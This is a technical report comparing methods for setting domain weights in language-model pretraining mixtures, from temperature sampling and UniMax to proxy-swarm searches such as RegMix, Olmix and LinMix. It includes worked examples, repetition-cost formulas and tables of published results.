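### Natural, uniform and hand-set proportions

Setting domain weights by a rule that involves no training takes the least compute. Natural proportions give every domain the same number of passes, which keeps the largest number of passes over any domain as low as possible. They are also the only common rule under which the mixture doesn't depend on where the domain boundaries are drawn. Splitting the web pages of the invented corpus into 24 topics would leave their total share at 80% under natural proportions, but would raise it from 33% to 92% under a uniform mixture.

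Hand-set mixtures usually start from natural proportions and give more weight to well-regarded sources such as Wikipedia. The mixture for OLMo 1.7, an open model, roughly doubled the natural share of Wikipedia and halved that of Common Crawl. *Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility* (Held, Paranjape and colleagues, 2025) notes that OLMo's developers did not publish a method for these adjustments and probably relied on intuition and some earlier experiments.

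### Temperature sampling

Temperature sampling produces mixtures between natural and uniform with a single setting, the temperature T. If pᵢ is the natural share of domain i, its weight is

qᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

At T = 1 the weights are the natural proportions, and as T grows they approach the uniform mixture. The invented corpus has natural shares of 0.80 for web text, 0.15 for code and 0.05 for papers. At T = 3.33 the exponent is 0.3, and raising the shares to that power gives 0.935, 0.566 and 0.407. Dividing each by their sum, 1.908, gives weights of about 0.49, 0.30 and 0.21. A budget of 500 billion tokens then covers about 30% of the web text, nearly all of the code, and the papers a little over twice.

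Developers of multilingual models use the method to give smaller languages more weight. Chen, Miao and colleagues list temperatures between 1.43 and 3.33 in published models. Many papers report α = 1/T instead, so α = 0.3 is the same setting as T = 3.33.

The rule's weakness is that a single number, the temperature T, sets both the balance among large domains and how often small ones repeat. The number of passes over a domain is proportional to its size raised to the power 1/T − 1, or about −0.7 when T = 3.33. In mC4, a web corpus of 107 languages and script variants, English has about 92,000 times as much text as Yoruba, the smallest language. At this temperature, the model would repeat the Yoruba text about 3,000 times as often as the English. In *UniMax*, Chung, Constant and colleagues (2023) calculated that with a trillion-token budget the smallest languages would repeat more than 100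 times.

### UniMax

UniMax, proposed by Chung and colleagues, spreads the budget as evenly as possible across domains without exceeding a fixed number of passes over any of them. It works through the domains from smallest to largest, at each step dividing the remaining budget equally among the domains that don't yet have an allocation. If the equal share exceeds the cap, the domain gets only what the cap allows, and the rest stays in the budget for the larger domains.

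Take domains of 200, 20 and 2 billion tokens, a budget of 100 billion and a cap of four passes:

1. An equal share is 33.3 billion, but four passes over the smallest domain provide only 8 billion. It gets 8 billion, and 92 billion remain.
2. The middle domain's equal share of the remainder is 46 billion. Its cap is 80 billion, so it gets the full share.
3. The largest domain gets the other 46 billion, less than a quarter of its text.

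The next table shows how the mixture changes with the budget. Its last column gives the number of passes over the smallest domain under temperature sampling with T = 3.33.

| Budget | 200B domain | 20B domain | 2B domain | Passes over the smallest, UniMax | Passes over the smallest, temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100B | 46B | 46B | 8B | 4 | 7 |
| 400B | 312B | 80B | 8B | 4 | 29 |
| 1,000B | 901B | 90B | 9B | 4.5 | 72 |

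In the last row every domain has reached its cap, and four passes over all the text provide only 888 billion tokens. The algorithm then scales up all the amounts, which exceeds the cap slightly and produces exactly the natural proportions. UniMax therefore moves from uniform towards natural proportions as text runs short.

Chung and colleagues compared UniMax with temperature sampling on models of up to 13 billion parameters, mostly capping each language at one pass over its data. UniMax had the highest average at every size on TyDi QA, which tests question answering in nine languages. In a longer run at the smallest of the three sizes, it scored 83.1, against 82.8 for T = 3.33 and 81.2 for natural proportions. These differences are small. The English score was only about 1% higher with natural proportions than with UniMax, although English made up 47.7% of the training text under natural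 proportions and about 1% under UniMax.

Larger models were more prone to overfitting on repeated data. At T = 3.33, the smallest model showed no clear overfitting on Yoruba, but the 13-billion-parameter model obviously overfitted. In the longer training run, even the smallest model began to overfit.

The result still depends on the partition. Chung and colleagues treat all languages as equally important, but acknowledge that a developer might prefer to treat all speakers equally, which would give Chinese far more text than Yoruba.

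### What repeated text costs

UniMax needs a cap, and the usual rule of thumb is four passes. It comes from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, in which Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained about 400 models on repeated text. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that read 44 billion tokens four times finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that read 178 billion different tokens once. They estimated the value of U unique tokens after r repetitions (passes minus one) as

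D′ = U · (1 + R* · (1 − e^(−r/R*)))

where D′ is the equivalent amount of fresh text and the fitted constant R* is about 15. Four passes are worth about 3.7 passes of fresh text and 16 passes about 10.5, and no number of passes is worth more than 16.

Under this formula, the value of repeated tokens can fall to zero but not below it, although in practice repetition can raise loss. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, therefore count repeated tokens as fresh and add a separate penalty for overfitting. In its simplest form the penalty is P · r · N/U, where N is the number of parameters and P is a fitted constant. They tested a more flexible version against the formula of Muennighoff and colleagues by training the model that each predicted to be best for 500 million unique tokens and a fixed amount of computation. Their model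 had 2.2 billion parameters and reached a perplexity of 17.7 after three passes over the data, while the model chosen with the Muennighoff formula had 950 million parameters and reached 19.3 after seven. Strong weight decay, a standard technique that keeps parameters small, reduced the penalty by about 70%.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the cost directly by training each model on both repeated and fresh text. The extra loss in bits per byte was close to

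0.0203 · z^1.07, where z = r · N/U

For a model with 300 million parameters trained on 6 billion tokens in total, making four passes over 1.5 billion tokens raised the loss by about 0.012 bits per byte, and making sixteen passes over 375 million raised it by about 0.29. A second pass was nearly as good as fresh text in every test. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones after four or five passes at up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter.

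The formula helps explain why studies disagree about large models. When Chai and Xiong gave every model the same billion unique tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 at 127 million parameters to under 4 at 2 billion. When the unique text grew in proportion to the model, it stayed near four on web text. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) similarly shows, in theory and in language-model experiments, that a larger dataset can be repeated more times. The order of the repeats also affects the loss, which rose by up to 0.46 bits per byte when each portion was repeated several times in a row instead of after a full pass through the dataset.

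In all these experiments the whole corpus repeats, whereas in a mixture usually only the small domains do. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 2,000 training runs in which a scarce domain repeated and an abundant one did not. The scarce domain's loss was often lowest after 15 to 20 passes. With 50 million tokens of German in an otherwise English mixture, German loss was lowest at a German share of 9.5% for a model with 101 million parameters and 1.9% for one with 539 million. Both shares amount to about 20 passes over the German text, because the larger model trained on more text overall. A developer who also cares about English loss might repeat the German fewer times.

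Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, found much lower limits in a similar design, possibly because their scarce domains were larger relative to the budget. Mathematics did best with about five passes, and code, Wikipedia and medical text with fewer. At five passes, the repeated text filled between an eighth and a half of training, and Chai and Xiong found that the harm from repetition rises faster than the repeated fraction. Domain size cannot be the whole explanation, however, because the best number of passes hardly changed when Li, Gu and colleagues varied the amount of unique text fourfold.

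The evidence on which domains tolerate repetition best also conflicts. Li, Gu and colleagues found that domains with a lower loss benefited from more passes. Chai and Xiong trained a small model separately on each of seven sources and found that repetition did more harm on the more predictable ones. After 16 passes, the loss on code was 0.16 bits per byte above its minimum, while the loss on books had not risen. Until someone explains the difference, predictability is a poor guide to setting a separate cap for each domain.

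Four passes is still a cautious cap for a domain that makes up much of the mixture, but a tiny domain among plenty of fresh text can probably be repeated more times. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, may need a lower cap. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that they overfit more as their total parameter count grows, though mixing in fresh text from a similar domain may help.

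If a cap leaves a domain too small, the developer can also widen its definition. Sedova and colleagues compared high-quality sets of different sizes from the same web corpus. After 30 billion training tokens, the best loss was 2.80 with the top 1% of documents and 2.33 with a set drawn from the top 10%. A narrower set did better early in training, before the model had trained on it so many times.

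### A comparison of nine mixtures

Held and colleagues compared simple rules with more elaborate methods. They trained models at six scales, from 550 million to 4.1 billion parameters, on Dolma, a public corpus of 15 collections and 2.1 trillion tokens. The nine baselines were the uniform mixture, natural proportions, the OLMo 1.7 mixture, UniMax, three versions of DoReMi and two of Online Data Mixing, a method that adjusts the weights during training.

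Held and colleagues tested each mixture in two settings. In the first, the models trained on up to 110 billion tokens, so text was plentiful. In the second, they simulated a 1.6-trillion-token run by shrinking every dataset until it repeated as often as it would at full scale. UniMax's cap was one pass in the first setting and two in the second.

They measured the loss on correct answers to tests of science, general knowledge, mathematics, programming and translation, and ranked the methods on each. The table shows average ranks at the largest scale among 15 methods: the nine baselines and six methods that use estimates of each dataset's usefulness. Lower ranks are better.

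| Method | Plentiful text | Scarce text |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 6.5 | 10.5 |
| Natural proportions | 10.4 | 5.6 |
| OLMo 1.7 (hand-set) | 9.5 | 5.4 |
| UniMax | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| DoReMi, best of three versions | 10.3 | 9.1 |
| Online Data Mixing, best of two versions | 5.1 | 8.5 |
| UtiliMax, utilities from training runs | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| UtiliMax, utilities from a language model | 3.4 | 2.9 |

UniMax beat the other eight baselines both when text was plentiful and when it was limited. The uniform mixture did well only when text was plentiful, probably because at 1.6 trillion tokens it would repeat Wikipedia more than 20 times. Natural proportions did well only when text was limited.

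Ranks can make small differences look large. With plentiful text, the largest UniMax model had a loss of 1.01 on mathematics, against 1.02 for the uniform mixture and 1.25 for natural proportions. On general knowledge, all three were between 1.44 and 1.45. When text is plentiful, the comparison is good evidence against natural proportions but weaker evidence that UniMax is better than a uniform mixture.

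### UtiliMax and utilities estimated by a language model

UniMax treats all datasets as equally useful. UtiliMax, which Held and colleagues developed, drops this assumption and borrows from portfolio theory, in which an investor weighs expected return against the risk of relying on a few assets. For n datasets, it chooses the weights that minimise

‖wᵀU − 1‖ + n · Σᵢ wᵢ²

subject to a cap on passes. (The paper prints "arg max" where it must mean "arg min".) Here w stands for the mixture weights, written q elsewhere in this report, and U is a table that scores each dataset's usefulness for each task from 0 to 1. The first term is the distance between the mixture's average scores and a perfect score of 1 on every task. The second is smallest when all weights are equal, so without the first term the method reduces to UniMax.

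The second term strongly limits how far the mixture can favour one dataset. Suppose one of 17 datasets is perfectly useful for all five tasks and the other 16 are useless. If no cap applies, UtiliMax gives the useful dataset only about 12% of the mixture and each of the others 5.5%. Spreading the weight this way guards against errors in the scores. When Held and colleagues removed the term, the average rank of the version based on training runs worsened from 4.1 to 8.2 with plentiful text and from 5.0 to 6.7 with scarce text.

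They obtained the scores in two ways. First, they trained a small model on each dataset alone and tested it on validation questions. The 17 training runs together used about a third as much computation as training the largest model in the study.

The second, Model Estimated Data Utility (MEDU), replaces the training runs with a language model, Llama 3 70B. The model reads sample questions from a benchmark and describes the kind of training text that would help. It then rates 256 documents from each dataset on a five-step scale from "Great" to "Useless". Held and colleagues convert these ratings to numbers from 1 to 0 and average them. This takes about one two-hundredth of the computation of one of the small training runs.

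MEDU's scores agreed only loosely with those from the training runs, correlating significantly on two of the five tasks. They were better at predicting how whole mixtures would perform. UtiliMax with MEDU had the best average rank in both situations at the largest scale. Over all six scales with plentiful text, however, its average rank was 5.3, behind UniMax at 4.7. The version based on training runs beat UniMax in only one of the four comparisons, the average over all scales with plentiful text (4.4 against 4.7). Both versions of UtiliMax also use the benchmarks on which Held and colleagues judged the mixtures, whereas UniMax needs only the size of each dataset, the token budget and a cap.

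## Searching with many small models and a fitted formula

Rules based only on domain sizes don't account for how useful each domain's text is. To measure this, developers usually train many small models on different mixtures, fit a formula that predicts a model's score from its mixture, and choose the mixture with the best predicted score.

### The procedure

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RegMix*, set out this procedure in a form that several later methods build on. They used 17 domains from The Pile and went through four steps:

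1. Sample mixtures. They drew random mixtures from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate proportions that sum to one. The draws centred on the natural proportions. A second setting controls how far they stray, from mixtures dominated by one or two domains to mixtures that barely differ from the centre, and they varied it to get both kinds.
2. Train a swarm. Each of 512 proxy models had one million parameters and trained on one billion tokens of its own mixture. The score was the loss on Pile-CC web text.
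3. Fit a regression from the 17 weights to the score.
4. Minimise the prediction. Predicting scores for a million untried mixtures takes less than ten seconds on an ordinary processor. They averaged the 100 mixtures with the lowest predicted loss.

The swarm took about 2% of the computation needed to train a single 1-billion-parameter model on 25 billion tokens. Liu, Zheng and colleagues also trained 64 models of that size on other mixtures, and the mixture from the search had a lower Pile-CC loss than any of them. Over the 13 downstream tests that their comparisons share, it averaged 49.0%, against 47.9% for the best of the 64 and 46.5% for the hand-set proportions of The Pile. However, a model trained on Pile-CC alone averaged 48.4% without any search. Much of the gain came from choosing a target that already favoured web text.

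### The log-linear law

Instead of letting an algorithm look for any pattern in the scores, a developer can assume a formula. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, proposed one that predicts the loss on each evaluation domain or task i separately. In the version that Chen, Murray and colleagues use in Olmix, it is

Lᵢ(q) = cᵢ + exp(Aᵢ · q), where Aᵢ · q = Aᵢ₁q₁ + … + Aᵢₘqₘ

The constant cᵢ is the loss that no change of mixture can remove. The coefficient Aᵢⱼ measures how training on domain j affects task i, and a lower value means a lower loss. Moving a share δ of the budget from domain k to domain j multiplies the removable part of the loss by exp((Aᵢⱼ − Aᵢₖ)δ), so only differences between coefficients matter for choosing a mixture. The original version also has a factor kᵢ in front of the exponential. Since the weights sum to one, adding ln kᵢ to every coefficient has the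 same effect, so each task needs only m + 1 parameters for m domains.

Suppose a programming test has c = 0.5 and coefficients of 0.2 for web pages, −1.8 for code and −0.6 for papers. The natural proportions of the invented corpus, (0.80, 0.15, 0.05), give A · q = −0.14 and a predicted loss of 0.5 + 0.87 = 1.37. The hand-set mixture, (0.60, 0.30, 0.10), gives A · q = −0.48 and a predicted loss of 1.12. Each further shift of ten percentage points from web pages to code would cut the removable part of the loss by 18%.

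Ye and colleagues arrived at the formula by experiment. They first trained models with 70 and 160 million parameters on five mixtures of GitHub code and web text. When they subtracted a constant from the loss on either domain, the logarithm of the result was linear in that domain's share. They then added books as a third domain, fitted four candidate formulas to 24 mixtures and tested them on eight others. Two formulas predicted well, and they kept the one with fewer parameters. Its average error on the GitHub loss was 0.037, compared with 0.88 for always guessing the middle of the observed range. They had ruled out a power law, the form that He and colleagues fitted to language families, because it predicts an infinite loss for a domain with no training text, whereas real models learn enough from other domains to keep the loss finite.

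On RedPajama, a public corpus, the method produced a mixture for training a one-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens. The model would have needed 48% more steps to perform as well on the default mixture.

The law is also easy to minimise because it is convex, so any local minimum is the global one and standard software can find it exactly. For a single task, the loss is lowest where Aᵢ · q is lowest, so the whole budget goes to the domain with the lowest coefficient. If repetition is capped, the budget goes to the best domains in order until it runs out. The optimal mixture is more balanced only when the objective combines several tasks that need different text.

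### Decision trees, Gaussian processes and searching in rounds

For its main results, RegMix used LightGBM, an algorithm that builds many small decision trees. Each tree splits the mixtures by thresholds, such as whether the web share exceeds 40%, and corrects errors left by the earlier trees. Trees can capture cases where one domain helps only in combination with another, but they need many runs to learn a pattern that is already built into a formula. On 256 unseen mixtures, the trees' predicted ranking had a correlation of 0.98 with the true one, against 0.90 for linear regression. Liu, Zheng and colleagues also found that adding runs improved predictions more than lengthening them did, as 512 proxies trained on 0.2 billion tokens gave better predictions than 128 trained on 0.8 billion.

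A Gaussian process assumes that similar mixtures have similar scores, and it gives an uncertainty for each prediction. The uncertainty helps a developer choose the next mixture to train on, since the best candidate may be one with a good predicted score or one whose score is highly uncertain.

CLIMB also searches in rounds, but its predictor uses decision trees. Diao and colleagues fit the predictor to a first batch of proxies, use it to find promising mixtures, train new proxies on those and fit it again. Chen, Murray and colleagues list 112 proxies of 350 million parameters each for CLIMB's 21 domains. The rounds concentrate later runs on promising mixtures, where accurate predictions matter most. But each round has to wait for the previous one to finish, and a bad first fit can direct later runs to the wrong mixtures.

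Each of these methods came with evidence that its own predictor fits well. Chen, Murray and colleagues compared five predictors on the same 24 web topics and 52 tests of mathematics, programming and question answering, and found that the best one depends on the number of runs. A power law from a method called BiMix fitted best with 25 runs, and the log-linear law fitted best from about 75. Even 118 runs were too few for LightGBM. They then used the predictors, fitted to 128 runs, to choose mixtures, and trained models with one billion parameters on them. The log-linear law's mixture had the lowest average loss.

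Researchers have not settled on which formula to use. In *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026), mixtures from an extended linear model gave lower perplexity than those from the exponential law, RegMix and BiMix in all four experimental settings. Other formulas, such as the one in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026), also take model size as an input.

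### How large the proxies must be and how many to train

Published methods have used proxies with between one million and 400 million parameters. Chen, Murray and colleagues tested how small a proxy can be by training proxies and billion-parameter models on the same mixtures and comparing how the mixtures ranked. The rankings correlated at about 0.9 for proxies with at least 15 million parameters, but at only 0.73 for proxies with one million.

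This appears to contradict RegMix, whose one-million-parameter proxies predicted the ranking of billion-parameter models with a correlation of 0.97. But Chen, Murray and colleagues inspected the public RegMix code and found that its smallest model has closer to 15 million parameters. RegMix also ranks mixtures by the loss on one kind of web text, which is probably easier to predict than an average over 52 varied tests.

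To find how many runs are needed, they tried swarms of m + 1 to 5(m + 1) proxies, where m is the number of domains, for m = 6, 12, 18 and 24. They measured how much worse each resulting mixture was than the best one they had found for the same domains. This gap shrank in nearly the same way for all four values of m as the multiple of m + 1 increased, and it was close to zero at 3(m + 1) runs. The number of runs needed therefore grows in proportion to the number of domains, whereas earlier work had assumed that it grows with the square.

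For 24 domains the recommendation comes to 75 runs. Measured as parameters times tokens, the cost relative to one model with a billion parameters and 100 billion tokens is

75 × (30 million × 3 billion) / (1 billion × 100 billion) = 0.0675

or about 7%. Relative to the pretraining of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, the same swarm costs about 0.004%.

The best way to sample mixtures depends on the domains. Chen, Murray and colleagues found that web topics gave better results with sparse mixtures, which leave out some domains entirely, while curated sources gave better results with mixtures that include every domain. They suggest this is because some web topics are useless enough to drop, whereas developers chose the curated sources for their value.

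### From predictions to a mixture

With a fitted law for each of n tasks, Olmix chooses the weights that minimise

(1/n) Σᵢ [cᵢ + exp(Aᵢ · q)] + λ Σⱼ qⱼ ln(qⱼ / pⱼ)

subject to qⱼ ≤ kNⱼ/R for every domain j

Here pⱼ is the natural share of domain j, Nⱼ its size in tokens, R the training budget and k the maximum number of passes over a domain. The second sum, known as the KL divergence, is zero at the natural proportions and grows as the mixture departs from them. λ controls how strongly this term keeps the mixture close to those proportions.

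Chen, Murray and colleagues varied these choices one at a time and trained billion-parameter models on the results. Lower is better.

| Choice | Average bits per byte |
|---|---|
| Olmix: one fit per task, caps applied in the final optimisation | 0.765 |
| One fit per family of tasks | 0.777 |
| One fit for the average of all tasks | 0.774 |
| Caps applied only when sampling the swarm | 0.775 |
| Caps applied in both places | 0.786 |

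Most of these differences are around 0.01, which is modest but not negligible given that optimising the web topics for Olmo 3 gained 0.056 in total. Separate fits help because tasks respond differently to the same text, and a single curve for the average hides this variation.

The caps on repetition work best when they apply only in the last step, when the optimiser chooses the mixture. A swarm that exceeds the caps covers more of the possible mixtures, and a proxy can safely train on a mixture that the full run could never use. If only the swarm is capped, the optimiser can still move beyond the mixtures it has seen and exceed the limit. With this setup, it chose a mixture that repeated one domain five times, although the limit was four.

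Capping the number of passes over the data changes the chosen mixture considerably. As Chen, Murray and colleagues raised the cap from two passes and finally removed it, the share of pages about software development kept rising and the share about literature kept falling. Under a tight cap, literature mainly filled the space left once more useful text had reached its limit.

### Reusing old proportions when the data changes

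When new data arrived, the Olmo 3 developers froze the proportions they had already found instead of repeating the search. Chen, Murray and colleagues call this mixture reuse. If three domains have weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 and a fourth arrives, the developer treats the first three as one domain and searches for only two weights. If the combined domain gets 0.4 and the new one gets 0.6, the full mixture is (0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6).

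They tested the idea on a sequence of five changes, starting from 24 web topics and ending with 64 domains, including programming languages and PDF topics. The table shows the improvement over natural proportions for billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens.

| Method | Proxy runs in total | Improvement in average bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| New search after every change | 832 | 12.2% |
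| Reuse of all unaffected proportions | 216 | 11.6% |
| Reuse, with some unaffected domains searched again | 272 | 12.0% |
| Reuse of old proxy runs instead of old proportions | 268 | 11.4% |
| New search after every change, with a smaller swarm | 216–272 | 10.8% |

Reusing all unaffected proportions took 74% fewer runs than searching again each time and kept 95% of the gain. Chen, Murray and colleagues proved that, if the log-linear law holds, the loss from reuse depends on how far the frozen proportions are from the ones that would now be best, and on how strongly the frozen and new domains affect the same tasks. When they added a large collection of code, for example, they also searched again for the weight of web pages about software development, because both kinds of text affect scores on programming tests.

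### LinMix and the design of the swarm

Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk, who developed *LinMix*, treat the search as a problem of attribution, in which the aim is to estimate how much each domain contributes to the score. They use the simplest possible predictor,

score(q) = β₁q₁ + … + βₘqₘ

and compare each βⱼ with the average, so that a positive value marks a domain of above-average usefulness. Such estimates are accurate only if the mixtures in the swarm differ enough. If text about gardening makes up between 0.9% and 1.1% of every mixture, random variation between runs will drown out its effect.

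LinMix therefore uses the most extreme mixtures that the caps allow. It puts the domains in random order and fills each one to its cap until the budget runs out, then uses the reverse order for the next proxy. With four domains capped at 40% each, the order C, A, D, B gives 40% C, 40% A, 20% D and no B. The reverse order gives 40% B, 40% D, 20% A and no C. Under simplifying assumptions, including equal caps, Baniecki and colleagues proved that no other sampling scheme is expected to provide more information about the domains' values. LinMix then builds the final mixture by filling the domains in order of their estimated value.

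Baniecki and colleagues compared LinMix with Dirichlet sampling on web text divided into 24 topics and then into 288 pairs of topic and format. The caps on domain weights ensured that no text would repeat in the full run. With 24 domains, all the predictors fitted well under either design. With 288, nearly every widely spread Dirichlet mixture broke a cap, so they had to sample Dirichlet mixtures close to the natural proportions. HellaSwag scores then varied only a fifth as much as with LinMix, and even with 1,024 runs no predictor achieved a rank correlation above 0.39.

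They then trained billion-parameter models on 32 billion tokens of the chosen mixtures. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with a separate mixture for each test.

| Method | ARC, 24 domains | HellaSwag, 24 domains | ARC, 288 domains | HellaSwag, 288 domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural proportions | 43.7 | 54.3 | 43.6 | 54.1 |
| RegMix | 49.6 | 56.3 | 44.9 | 54.7 |
| Olmix | 48.6 | 55.0 | 43.5 | 55.0 |
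| LinMix | 51.0 | 56.8 | 51.1 | 61.5 |

With 24 domains, LinMix has only a small lead. Its plain version concentrated training on four topics and scored 54.3% on HellaSwag, no better than natural proportions. Baniecki and colleagues raised the score to 56.8% by replacing qⱼ with ln qⱼ in the objective, which rewards spreading the budget over more domains.

With 288 domains, the lead over RegMix and Olmix is large, but the sampling design explains only part of it. Fitting the same linear model to the Dirichlet swarm produced a mixture that scored 59.7% on HellaSwag. On this test, most of the lead therefore seems to come from the linear model and how it allocates the budget.

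In a larger test, they trained models with four billion parameters on 80 billion tokens from 40 domains, adding mathematics and 15 programming languages to the web topics. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, the model trained on LinMix's mixture solved 44.4%, while those trained on the natural, RegMix and Olmix mixtures each solved about 30%. On HumanEval, which was not used in that search, LinMix scored 28.0% and Olmix 24.4%. On GSM8K, LinMix scored 33.7% and Olmix 29.4%. Baniecki and colleagues trained only one model per mixture, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

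The swarms took a lot of compute relative to these models. The 512 proxies used for the four-billion-parameter results took about 1,300 processor-hours, compared with 1,700 for one of the final models. The 1,024 proxies for 288 domains took around three times as long as training a billion-parameter model. Such a search is worthwhile only if the final run is much larger or the same swarm will be used for many models.

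### Combining models trained on single domains

Belenki, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models*, reduce the number of runs by training one proxy, called a data expert, on each domain. They approximate a model trained on mixture q by averaging the experts' predictions:

p(next token) = Σⱼ qⱼ · pⱼ(next token)

The experts process the evaluation text once. Evaluating a new mixture then requires only a weighted sum for each token, with no further training.

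The approximation is flawed because its weights don't depend on the preceding text. Belenki and colleagues proved that an ideal learner would also combine the experts' predictions, but would weight expert j in proportion to qⱼ times the probability of the preceding text in domain j. Suppose code and novels each make up half of a mixture, and the text so far is 99 times as likely in code. The ideal learner then gives the code expert a weight of 99%, while the simple average gives it 50%.

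As a result, the average predicts actual losses badly but ranks mixtures well. On SlimPajama, a corpus with seven domains, its squared error was more than twice that of a baseline that predicted the same loss for every mixture. Yet its rank correlation was 0.91 with seven training runs. Belenki and colleagues got better results by using both the experts' predicted losses and the mixture weights as inputs to a regression. The next table shows rank correlations on 48 unseen mixtures for predictors fitted to 25 runs.

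| Predictor | Mixture weights only | With the experts' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.23 | 0.98 |
| Decision trees | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Gaussian process | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Log-linear law | 0.92 | not tested |

The experts' predictions are useful inputs because they already reflect the curved relationship between weights and loss, which a linear model cannot represent by itself. Chen, Miao and colleagues describe a related method, MixMin, which also uses a combination of single-domain models in place of a model trained on mixed data.

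Another shortcut is to merge the experts by averaging their parameters instead of their predictions. This can work when all the experts start from the same pretrained model. For experts trained from scratch, Belenki and colleagues found that it can produce nonsense, because separately trained networks may store the same knowledge in different places. Merging also requires running a new model for every candidate mixture, which averaging predictions avoids.

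### How the search goes wrong

Most basically, the predictor can fail because it has too little information. A log-linear law for 24 domains has 25 parameters, so 25 runs are just enough to determine it, and any noise in the scores distorts the coefficients. A larger set of runs can still provide too little information if its mixtures are too similar. In the LinMix experiments with 40 domains, the 512 Dirichlet runs gave only moderately accurate predictions, and the mixture that RegMix chose for GSM8K scored 13.5%, compared with 21.4% for natural proportions.

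Choosing the mixture with the lowest predicted loss can go wrong even when the predictor is fairly accurate, because that prediction is often too low. If 1,000 mixtures are equally good and their prediction errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.01, the lowest predicted loss will typically be about 0.03 below the true value, but choosing that mixture gains nothing. Chen, Murray and colleagues saw a similar effect in practice. The solver found the mixture with the lowest predicted loss when there was no pull towards natural proportions, but billion-parameter models did better on the mixture it found with a pull of λ = 0.05. Averaging the 100 mixtures with the best predictions, as in RegMix, also avoids relying on a single estimate that may be low by chance.

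The search can also find a mixture that does well on the wrong target. Belenki and colleagues optimised mixtures for three targets: the average loss on the seven training domains, the average loss on a few question-answering tests, and the sum of the two. They then trained billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and evaluated them on ten other tests.

| Target | Average perplexity on the training domains | Accuracy on ten other tests |
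|---|---|---|
| None (natural proportions) | 8.45 | 37.0% |
| Training domains | 8.04 | 35.2% |
| Question-answering tests | 10.44 | 38.2% |
| Both | 9.26 | 38.3% |

The first search gave the lowest perplexity on the training domains but made the model worse at the other tests. Among the smaller models, those with lower loss on GitHub and arXiv text tended to have slightly lower accuracy. Optimising for tests worked better, and it also improved results on tests that the search had not used.

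However, a mixture can be fitted too closely to the peculiarities of a test. In HellaSwag, a model has to pick the most plausible continuation of everyday scenes and instructions. When optimised for this test, the plain version of LinMix gave the maximum allowed weight to four topics: health, home and hobbies, food, and adult content. Few developers would want a general-purpose model trained mainly on these. A broad suite of tests reduces the problem but does not remove it, because the choice of tests still determines how much each skill counts. Olmix counts subtasks, such as the parts of MMLU or the individual languages in a programming benchmark, as separate tests, so adding more programming languages would shift the mixture towards code even if the developer's priorities had not changed.

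### Minimising the worst task with the same fits

Almost all of these searches minimise an average or a single loss. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Aioli*, a method that changes the proportions during training, describe existing methods as minimising average loss under different assumptions about how loss depends on the mixture. Nothing in the procedure requires an average, though. Once there is a separate fit for every task, a developer can minimise the worst task without training another proxy:

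minimise t, subject to Lᵢ(q) − bᵢ ≤ t for every task i

The baseline bᵢ corrects for differences in difficulty. With log-linear fits the problem remains convex, and the fitted constant cᵢ is a natural baseline. The excess loss is then exp(Aᵢ · q), which increases with Aᵢ · q, so minimising the worst excess loss means minimising the largest of the weighted sums Aᵢ · q. This is a linear programme, one of the easiest optimisation problems to solve.

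As an example with two domains and two tasks, suppose the coefficients for web pages and code are 0 and −2 on a programming test, and −0.69 and 0.11 on a test of general knowledge.

| Objective | Share of code | Excess loss, programming | Excess loss, knowledge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 57% | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| Worst task | 25% | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

Optimising for the average favours code because code improves programming quickly and harms general knowledge slowly. Optimising for the worst task means adding code only until the result on the knowledge test becomes worse than the result on the programming test.

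Prediction errors matter more for this objective. In an average over 52 tests, independent errors largely cancel, leaving about a seventh of the error in a single prediction. A maximum, however, tends to pick out a test whose loss the predictor overestimates. If all 52 tests had the same true excess loss, the largest prediction would typically be too high by more than twice the standard error of a single prediction, and the optimiser would shift the mixture towards a test that doesn't need it. The constants cᵢ are also estimates, and an error in one makes its task look better or worse served than it is. Grouping the tests into a few families and protecting the worst family would reduce the noise, but could hide a weak test within a family.

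A more cautious option is to keep the average as the objective but require that no task has a higher predicted loss than under natural proportions. This problem is also convex, and it has a solution as long as the natural proportions fall within the caps. For the Olmo 3 web topics, where optimising the average made 13 of 54 tasks worse, adding this constraint would have shown how much of the average gain depended on making those tasks worse.

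## Whether a mixture found with small models suits a large one

A search with small proxy models finds a mixture that is good for a small model and a short training run. The full-size model may have a thousand times as many parameters and train on a thousand times as much text. Methods that transfer a mixture directly from the proxy to the main model assume that mixtures rank in largely the same order for both, as Chen, Miao and colleagues point out.

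### Similar rankings and identical best weights

The best weights can change with model size even when the ranking of mixtures is largely stable. If the top two of ten mixtures swap places on a larger model and the rest keep their order, the rank correlation is still 0.99. For most purposes this is harmless, because the mixture that was best on the small model is still one of the best on the large one. It matters when the ranking shifts steadily with scale, because a thousandfold increase could then move the best weights a long way.

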